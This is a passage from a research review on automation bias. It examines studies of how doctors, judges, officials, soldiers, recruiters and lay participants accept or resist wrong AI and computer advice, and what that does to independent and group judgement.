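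The 7% figure is much lower than the 54% from the ear study, but the two percentages may not cover the same cases. The 174 right answers that participants gave up in the ear study are also 22% of all cases with wrong advice and 3% of all diagnoses.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians to look for torn ligaments in scans of 200 knees, with and without AI. Accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it, and the researchers attributed 45.5% of the remaining errors to automation bias. Per 1,000 readings, errors fell from 128 to 36, and about 16 of those 36 were due to automation bias. Automation bias made up a large share of the errors mainly because the AI had helped clinicians avoid so many others.

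### Whether experience protects

Experienced doctors are generally right more often than inexperienced ones when the AI's advice is wrong. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists, who averaged over 15 years of practice according to the Radiological Society of North America, were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. Without a round of unaided reading for comparison, this could mean that they resist wrong advice better or only that they know more to begin with.

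In the ear study, on the three photographs with wrong advice, accuracy fell from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years' experience and from 35% to 17% among medical students. The experienced doctors remained much more accurate than the students, but their accuracy fell by about as many percentage points. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that incorrect suggestions did not mislead the most experienced group, because an index of automation bias was 0.9 for these doctors and 1.4 for the students. A value above 1 means that the AI was misleading people.

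The published counts show that the index is the number of right answers participants gave up divided by the number they kept. For all participants, that was 174 divided by 148, or 1.2. The value of 0.9 for experienced doctors means that they gave up about 47% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, compared with about 58% for students, so experience offered only limited protection.

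More experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. But the knee study found automation bias at every level of expertise, and the NHS readers who missed so many cancers when the AI didn't flag them had a median of 14 years' experience.

The most dramatic difference between trained clinicians and trainees comes from very few decisions. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 21 clinicians review children's records, each judging two cases with AI support and two without. When the AI was wrong, fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time and trainees 0%. The percentages and totals imply only six such decisions by trained clinicians and four by trainees. One more correct decision would have raised the trainees' score to 25%.

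Less skilled doctors may also gain the most from AI advice. In the simulated consultations, the doctors with the lowest unaided accuracy improved by about 35 points with the assistant, while the best showed no clear change. The assistant helped most with the hardest cases, but in the easiest quarter of cases, doctors' accuracy was about 8 points lower with it than without it. Cusacovich and colleagues treat these results as exploratory. Still, the results suggest that inexperienced doctors should not simply avoid AI, because it may help them the most even if it also misleads them the most.

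### Average accuracy and the share of wrong advice

Whether AI raises average accuracy depends heavily on how often it is wrong, and in many of these studies the researchers chose that rate.

| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Average accuracy without AI | Average accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eardrums (Hedman and colleagues) | 14% | 64% | 75% |
| Autism records (Leroy and colleagues) | 24% | 67% | 57% |
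| Mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | 30% | not measured | 62% to 71%, by experience |
| Simulated consultations (Cusacovich and colleagues) | 36% (leading diagnosis) | 62% | 75% (any of three diagnoses) |
| Written cases (Qazi and colleagues) | 50% | not measured | 73% |

Only the autism study found a fall, and it was small enough to be due to chance. The same kind of tool can help or harm, depending on its errors. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (JAMA, 2023) summarises a large randomised study of hospital clinicians in 13 American states. A standard AI model raised their diagnostic accuracy, while a systematically biased one lowered it.

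Researchers include so much wrong advice because doctors would otherwise see too few errors to measure their effect. If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and each doctor sees 20 cases, the average doctor sees one error. But the results have to be rescaled to the error rate of a tool in a clinic before anyone can conclude much about its effects there.

In the ear study, right advice raised doctors' accuracy by 16 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by the same amount. If a real tool were wrong in only 5% of cases and doctors responded to it in the same way, 950 of every 1,000 patients would get right advice, which would add 152 correct diagnoses (950 × 0.16). The other 50 would get wrong advice, which would remove 8 (50 × 0.16).

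| Share of advice that is wrong | Correct diagnoses gained per 1,000 patients | Correct diagnoses lost per 1,000 patients | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 152 | 8 | +144 |
| 14%, as in the experiment | 137 | 23 | +114 |
| 30% | 112 | 48 | +64 |
| 50% | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The doctors' susceptibility to wrong advice is identical in every row. At 50% the tool looks useless, and at 5% it looks excellent.

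The weakest assumption is that doctors would respond in the same way to a tool that is nearly always right. People probably check such a tool less, as the research on complacency suggests, so they may give up right answers more often when it does fail. This would not reverse the result even in the worst case. Without AI, participants were right on 41% of the photographs that came with wrong advice. If doctors were right at the same rate and gave up all of those right answers, a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases would lose about 21 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients instead of 8, far fewer than the 152 it adds.

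The result is more sensitive to how much doctors gain from right advice. In general, advice raises average accuracy only if

*share of advice that is wrong < gain from right advice ÷ (gain from right advice + loss from wrong advice).*

In the ear study this limit is 16 ÷ 32, or 50%, but the participants were not very accurate on their own, so they had plenty of room to improve. Suppose right advice adds only 2 points because the doctors are already good, while wrong advice lowers accuracy by 32 points, the same drop as for NHS readers on cancers that the AI missed. The limit is then 2 ÷ 34, or about 6%, and a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases barely improves accuracy. Some errors may also do more harm than others. At the 5% error rate in the table, the tool adds 19 correct diagnoses for each one lost, so it would do more harm than good only if the lost diagnoses mattered more than 19 times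 as much on average. That is unlikely for earaches, but it could be true if the tool helped with minor conditions and occasionally led doctors to miss a cancer.

Results from large trials with real patients do not need to be rescaled, because the AI makes errors at their natural rate. Sánchez describes the largest such trial, MASAI in Sweden, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancer is far rarer in screening than in the NHS experiment, where 40 of the 60 cases had cancer and the AI had missed 14 of them.

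If radiologists in the trial had been overlooking cancers because the AI did not flag them, more cancers should have been found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Automation bias may still have delayed some women's diagnoses, but any cancers missed this way were fewer than the additional cancers that radiologists found with the AI's help.

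## Studies of officials, judges, soldiers and recruiters

In the medical experiments, researchers could mark the doctors' answers against a known diagnosis, but many decisions in government and business have no known right answer. Nobody can look up whether a judge should have jailed a 19-year-old burglar, so a judge who departs from a computer's recommendation may be mistaken or may have a different aim. Officials and recruiters also have rules to follow, careers to protect and opinions about the people whose cases they decide. Partly for these reasons, and partly because researchers have compared different things, the evidence that people in these jobs defer to machines is more mixed than the evidence from medicine.

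### Advice from a machine and advice from a person

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, looked for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants chose which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a prediction of the teachers' performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

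The 605 people in the first experiment and the 904 in the second were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to act on a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

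In the third experiment, 1,345 Dutch civil servants showed neither pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made them wary. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

Participants may have relied too much on both the algorithm and the expert, so these results do not show that people resist bad advice from algorithms. A comparison with unaided decisions, as in the NHS mammogram study, could reveal over-reliance that a comparison between the algorithm and the expert cannot.

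Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) also compared machine advice with human advice in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, and did find a difference. They asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a pupil's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were right. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with a single right answer, which deserved a 2. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest that an AI had.

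| Mark of 5 out of 10 | Fair mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the 5 was too harsh, teachers ended up 0.30 marks further from the fair mark under the AI label than under the colleague label, after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). That difference is 22% of the distance under the colleague label. For lenient marks, the difference could easily be due to chance. An experiment that mixed harsh and lenient errors might therefore have found little or no effect.

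The checklist gave every teacher the evidence needed to correct the mark, so accepting the AI's error counts as automation bias even under Jovchevski and colleagues' strict definition. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have marked 3 too low, and on average teachers corrected only about half of that error under either label. Most of the remaining error came from deferring to an existing mark, whether it was attributed to a person or an AI, and only a small part came from the AI label itself.

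Goulas and colleagues think teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they saw the AI as competent. But after marking, teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Each teacher also marked only one exercise. In ordinary marking, without a checklist, teachers might rely on the AI more or trust their own reading more.

Other research suggests that officials follow advice mainly when they already agree with it. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional judgement. Officers like these would catch some of an AI's errors, but a fair AI would do little to correct their prejudices. Snow interviewed frontline officials for *From satisficing to artificing*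 and found that most combined their tool's output with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. Interviews probably understate deference, because people who have stopped checking may not realise it.

### Judges and risk scores

Many American judges see a risk score before setting bail or passing sentence. The score is a statistical prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Reformers often hoped the scores would reduce the number of people in jail. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) pointed out that the effect on jail numbers depends on how judges use the scores.

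A 2011 Kentucky law made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, though judges could override it if they gave a reason. Stevenson found that judges changed their practice at first, then gradually returned to their old habits. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. This resembles selective adherence, since judges treated defendants with the same score differently depending on their race.

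Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied sentencing in Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s. People convicted of nonviolent felonies who scored below a cutoff received a recommendation for diversion, an alternative to jail or prison. People just below and just above the cutoff are nearly alike, so comparing them isolates the effect of the recommendation. The group just below was 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

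The recommendation influenced judges, but they did not always follow it. Fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it, so judges were often harsher than the system advised. They were more lenient with young defendants, who had high scores because youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the probability of incarceration for young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. Because judges used their discretion, it rose by only 4 points.

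Whether this was under-reliance depends on the purpose of sentencing. If the only aim is to prevent crime, the judges were ignoring useful information. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame, and a risk score does not measure blame. The scores were also weak predictors, since predictions of this kind explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending even under ideal conditions. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use them less over time.

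Judges' discretion did not always help disadvantaged defendants. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores widened racial gaps in sentencing statewide, but the gaps grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. This happened because Black defendants had higher scores on average and because judges treated white defendants with high scores more leniently than Black defendants with the same scores.

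Judges may also follow a score to protect themselves, even if they have no particular faith in the algorithm. Virginia designed its risk assessment for sex offenders so that it could only lengthen the recommended sentences of high-risk people, yet average sentences fell after courts adopted it. In interviews, judges said they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gives a judge political cover for a lenient sentence. Albright's later work supports this idea with evidence from Kentucky, where recommendations for leniency made lenient bail decisions more common in borderline cases.

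The most direct test took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where Imai, Jiang and colleagues randomised whether a judge saw a risk assessment in about 1,900 cases (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2023). Seeing it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. In a later analysis of the experiment, Imai and others found that the recommendations did not make bail decisions more accurate, and that always following the algorithm would have produced worse decisions than the judge's own. On that evidence, the judge was right not to defer, but results from one county may not apply to judges elsewhere.

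### Robodebt and Horizon

Official inquiries found that two government scandals often cited as examples of blind trust in computers had causes other than automation bias. Neither scandal involved modern AI.

Robodebt was an Australian scheme, begun in 2015, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It compared the income that people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the two did not match and the person supplied no further information, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year. For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose their job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The system would count A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight on benefits and calculate a debt that the person did not owe.

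Officials had used averaging before, but they had also investigated discrepancies, for example by asking employers for payroll records. Robodebt removed much of this work and left recipients to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips several years old. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the scheme was unlawful and that government lawyers had warned about income averaging before it began. The proposal to cabinet did not disclose the problem. When an outside law firm also concluded in 2018 that the method was unlawful, the department left the advice in draft. These were failures of policy and law, along with concealment. Automation bias can have played only a limited part, because in many cases no official examined the debt before the letter went out. The term would describe an official who accepted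 the system's figure despite payslips that contradicted it, but not one who averaged someone's income because the department's instructions required it.

The British case came closer to automation bias. From 1999, Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Errors in the software made money appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters, who ran the branches, make up the shortfalls, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. UK courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

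Investigators showed automation bias when they took a shortfall on the screen as proof of theft and did not look for another explanation after the subpostmaster protested. The law made this worse because English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence of a fault, but subpostmasters could rarely get the data they needed to do so.

But the Post Office also had evidence against Horizon that it kept from the people it had prosecuted. In 2013 a barrister advised it that an expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The convicted subpostmasters did not learn of this advice until 2020. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, in the first volume of its final report (2025), found that Post Office employees knew or should have known that the system could make errors, while the organisation kept insisting that its data was accurate.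 Training investigators to question computer output would have addressed only part of the problem, because the Post Office had an interest in defending the system.

### Soldiers

Armed forces have little time to check advice and a lot to lose from following bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the United States has used the Maven Smart System in its war against Iran to get target information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Rejecting correct advice is also dangerous. The paper gives the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

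Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an aircraft recognition experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then judged ten images, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Some participants read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and others read that it was still being tested.

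Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the AI's advice on the five easier images, where participants could see enough to check it.

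| | Public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong recommendation | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch when the recommendation was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

Kahn and colleagues count the second row as automation bias and the third as algorithm aversion, and conclude that people in both groups were more likely to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice. The counts do not support this comparison. The advice was right in about half of all decisions, or roughly 800 for the public, so counting all 718 failures to switch as rejections would mean that the public rejected right advice about 90% of the time. The third row probably includes everyone who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The true rate of aversion must be much lower, but it can't be calculated from the table.

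The percentages in the second row understate over-reliance because they also include decisions where the AI was right. When it was wrong, about 18% of the public's decisions and 8% of the cadets' were switches to its answer. Even these figures include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so could not be misled by it. In the practice round, the public identified 52% of aircraft correctly and the cadets 77%. If they did equally well in the main task, the public gave up a right answer about 35% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the cadets about 10%. These estimates are rough, but they are closer to what Schemmer and colleagues' method measures.

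The cadets therefore seem to have been much less susceptible than the public. They also paid more attention to the system's quality, switching nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain the difference, but people were not randomly assigned to West Point, so other differences between the groups could explain it. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. The public chose correctly 52% of the time, barely better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice images measure skill only crudely. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers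 accounted for the other differences, which is a reason to doubt that AI training was the cause.

The experiment also does not account for orders or organisation. Kahn and colleagues note that if an army's procedures require staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the commanders who wrote the procedures. A soldier following those procedures, like the officials who applied Robodebt's averaging rule, may have no bias that training could correct.

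### Recruiters and job applicants

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, tested whether people pass on an AI's racial bias when choosing job applicants. In the experiment, 528 people chose among applicants for 16 occupations, using CVs of similar quality that indicated race through names and membership of community groups. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no group, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some did so even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

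The 90% figure is a maximum, and the participants were not professional recruiters with a vacancy to fill. Since the applicants were about equally good, any single choice that followed the AI was defensible, and participants may have used the recommendation to break ties. But when many people break ties in the same direction, the result is discrimination.

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found a more encouraging pattern among professionals. They analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI suggested 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the suggestions or skip them, and could then search the database by hand. They did not see candidates' names, photographs or gender.

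Kaya and Bogers divided the proportion of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the proportion of men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means that recruiters were equally likely to contact women and men. The last column of the table shows what each ratio would mean if the database held as many women as men.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women to men | Women contacted for every 100 men |
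|---|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's suggestions | 0.813 | 81 |
| The AI alone (its top suggestions) | 0.699 | 70 |
| Recruiters who looked at the suggestions | 0.854 | 85 |

If recruiters had copied the AI, the last row would be close to 70. Instead, they picked a more balanced group from its list, with a ratio of 0.791. Among the candidates they later found by hand, the ratio was 0.876. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together were fairer than either alone.

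The evidence that recruiters corrected the AI's list is stronger than the evidence that the AI made recruiters fairer. Recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, partly based on the industry and the difficulty of the vacancy. The AI's top suggestions were already slightly more balanced, at 0.710, for the vacancies where recruiters used them, so part of the gap between 81 and 85 may come from the type of job. A ratio of 1 is also not necessarily the right target for each vacancy, because the calculation uses the whole database and the balance of qualified men and women varies widely between occupations.

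The two hiring studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Wilson and colleagues gave participants a few applicants and deliberately racially biased recommendations, while Jobindex's recruiters were experienced and could search the database themselves, and the bias they faced was less obvious. Their employer also told them to contact 15 to 25 candidates for each vacancy, which left room for people the AI had ranked low. Professional experience alone does not reliably protect recruiters. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a better AI.

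A candidate whom a recruiter never contacts does not know that the vacancy existed or that an AI ranked them 150th for it. A prejudiced recruiter affects only the vacancies they handle, but Jobindex used the same ranking model, without retraining it, for all 58,765 vacancies. Jobindex's recruiters could still find people the model had missed. If an employer's software hides every applicant below a cutoff, even a careful recruiter cannot consider them.

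## What AI advice does to independent thinking

The argument's second premise is that people come to accept a machine's answers instead of thinking for themselves. Someone who accepts a wrong recommendation may have thought about the case and been persuaded, or may not have thought about it at all. Researchers can't see thinking directly, but they can look for four things that independent thinkers do: form a view before seeing the machine's answer, check that answer against other evidence, disagree when they have reason to, and withhold judgement when they don't know.

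Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to an outside aid, such as a calculator, and it often frees people to think about something more important. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) contrast it with cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. For example, someone choosing a mortgage is offloading if they decide which costs matter and ask a chatbot to add up the interest, but surrendering if they ask it which mortgage to take and sign up for that one without further thought.

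In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave says that surrender can still make sense when the AI is right, as it often is. Shaw worries that people who find AI good at writing code, for example, will gradually come to trust it just as much on subjects where it is less reliable.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments in which 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to a chatbot, GPT-4o, could use it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to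 the others, with a short explanation each time.

The first row of the table comes from the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory. The other rows come from the third experiment, in which some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately after answering whether it was right.

| Share of puzzles solved | Without AI | AI available and right | AI available and wrong |
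|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by about 14 when it was wrong. By the formula from the ear study, access to this AI would lower average accuracy only if it were wrong more than about 64% of the time. GPT-4o gave so many wrong answers only because the researchers had told it to.

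Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence, from 65 to 77 out of 100, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People with the chatbot solved about 51% of all the puzzles, compared with 46% for people without it, so their confidence rose by more than their accuracy. Confidence did not fall noticeably among those who happened to receive more wrong answers. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer separately and were about equally confident whether the AI had been right or wrong.

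Shaw and Nave estimated that, across their three experiments, people gave the AI's answer 73% of the time when they consulted it and it was wrong, which they count as surrender. People overruled the AI and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, which counts as offloading. In the remaining 7% of cases, they overruled it but still got the puzzle wrong.

The AI's wrong answer was always the tempting one, so many people would have given it without the AI. In the first experiment, people who consulted a wrong AI gave its answer 80% of the time, but people without AI also got 54% of the puzzles wrong, a difference of 26 points. The experiments didn't record people's answers before they consulted the AI, so they can't show whether someone adopted its answer without thinking or had already made the same mistake.

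People who received both payment and feedback overruled wrong AI advice in 42% of cases, compared with 20% for other participants. Shaw and Nave conclude that the combination reduces surrender to AI. But it also made people much better at the puzzles without AI, so more of them could work out the right answer themselves. Compared with puzzles done without AI, wrong advice reduced the number of right answers by just under 30% in both groups. Payment and feedback may therefore have made people think harder without making them less susceptible to wrong advice, although the comparison is rough because each person did only one puzzle without AI.

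In the second experiment, a 30-second limit per puzzle lowered accuracy without AI from 47% to 33%. People who used the chatbot at least twice also did worse under the limit, by about nine percentage points when the chatbot was right and eight when it was wrong. But the limit hardly changed how often people followed a wrong answer after asking for it (75% without the limit and 72% with it), so most of the drop in accuracy seems to have come from having less time to solve the puzzle.

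People differed widely in how they used the chatbot. About a third of those in the second experiment consulted it once or never, and they did about as well as people without access. People who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often. In the first experiment, the odds of doing so were about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of additional trust. People who enjoy effortful thinking and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test did better when the AI was wrong.

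### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured disagreement but not the willingness to withhold judgement. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested that willingness in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. Such details rarely appear in online text, so a language model is likely to make them up. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong.

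In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3%. The next experiment, with 812 people, also measured confidence and accuracy. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| | No AI, no payment | AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
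| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Right answers | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

With these payments, answering is worthwhile only when a person is more than 50% likely to be right. Based on the averages in the table, people without AI lost about 8 cents over the six questions, and people with AI lost about 38 cents. They could have avoided any loss by declining every question. People without AI also answered too often, since only about 42% of their answers were right, but access to AI made this mistake much more expensive.

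Payment made people consult the AI slightly less, on an average of 4.9 questions out of six instead of 5.4, and made those with access to it more accurate. When Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with a reminder of the payments beside every question, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2%, but people without AI who saw the same reminder declined 41% of the time. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

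The fall in right answers is better evidence of over-reliance than the drop in "I don't know". Without payment, people with AI gave only about a third as many right answers as people without it, so many must have given the AI's answer instead of one they remembered or could have worked out. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" cannot be sensible delegation either, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions the model would get wrong. Someone who looks up a fact in a normally reliable source has no reason to go on saying "I don't know", and the experiments did not compare the AI with an encyclopaedia or a knowledgeable friend.

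Better models would have given better advice. When the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three answered most of them correctly but failed on the hardest one, about a character's car. A person using one of these models would probably have gained from accepting its answer instead of saying "I don't know" on most of the questions, but would have been misled about the car. The experiments don't show whether people would decline to answer more often if the model did.

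Both sets of experiments took place in single sessions. They show that people readily accept AI answers in place of their own, but they don't test the second premise, which is about a habit that develops over months of use.

### Surveys and brain recordings

Studies of regular AI users come closer to testing a habit, but their designs are weaker. Lee and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 people who used AI in office and professional work. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. These self-reports may be inaccurate, and thinking less about a task that the AI does well may be sensible.

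Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. Because the survey was done at a single point in time, it cannot show whether AI use caused the lower scores or people who dislike hard thinking choose to use AI more. Shaw and Nave found some support for the second explanation in their first experiment, where people who enjoyed effortful thinking less opened the chatbot more often.

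Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), at MIT, recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no aid. Those using ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, and most could not quote from the essays they had just written. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call this weak evidence at most, because the study was small and short and neuroscientists dispute whether lower connectivity indicates impairment. The lower connectivity may only mean that the writers were doing less work, which would also explain why they remembered less of the text. The results suggest that people put in less effort while using ChatGPT, but they don't show a lasting loss of ability.

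### Whether thinking with a tool is still one's own

Some philosophers would reject the comparison between a person's own thinking and a tool's. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down the information he needs in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while other people recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does the same job as memory. If so, a chatbot may also be part of the mind of a person who reasons with it, and that person may still be thinking for themselves.

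The example is a problem for anyone worried about uncritical acceptance. Clark and Chalmers counted the notebook as part of Otto's mind partly because he trusts it automatically, as people trust their memories. The possibility of error does not distinguish the chatbot from the notebook either, since someone could alter Otto's notes, and ordinary memory is often wrong.

A more important difference is where the content comes from. Otto wrote the address down after learning it and accepting it as true, whereas a chatbot's answer may be a conclusion its user has never considered. Kallel and El Louadi argue that earlier tools mostly stored or passed on the results of human reasoning, while AI agents can draw the conclusion in a person's place. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of AI use on maths problems, cites the philosopher Pritchard for a similar distinction. Someone who uses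 a calculator for the arithmetic still decides how to solve the problem, but generative AI can make that decision too. On this account, the objection applies to offloading but not to surrender.

Even if Clark and Chalmers's argument covers the chatbot, and the chatbot's conclusions count as the user's own, a hospital that asks a doctor to check an AI's diagnosis still wants a second judgement. It would have only one judgement if the doctor and the AI formed a single extended mind.

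### When many people ask the same model

A second judgement is more valuable when many people decide together. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them (*Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, 2025). The majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. The theorem works because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If everyone consults the same model, they make the same mistakes, which don't cancel out.

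Suppose each person in a group is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and an AI is right 80% of the time. In the middle row of the table, each person has a 60% chance of following the AI and otherwise relies on their own judgement.

| | One person is right | Majority of 9 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the AI | 70% | 90% | more than 99.9% |
| Each person follows the AI 60% of the time | 76% | 81% | 80% |
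| Everyone always follows the AI | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Using the AI makes each person more accurate but the group less accurate. In the middle row, when the AI is right, each person is right 88% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7), and the majority is almost certainly right. When the AI is wrong, each person is right only 28% of the time (0.4 × 0.7), and a large majority is almost certainly wrong. Even a very large group can therefore hardly be more accurate than the AI. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes the same limit for voters who follow one influential source.

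Shared advice does less damage when people follow it less often. In this example, the majority of a very large group would still be right when the AI was wrong if each person had less than about a 29% chance of following it. The example makes groups look more accurate than they are, because people's errors are rarely independent. If most people fall for the same tempting answer, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If the AI were right 99% of the time, a group of nine would be right more often by following it.

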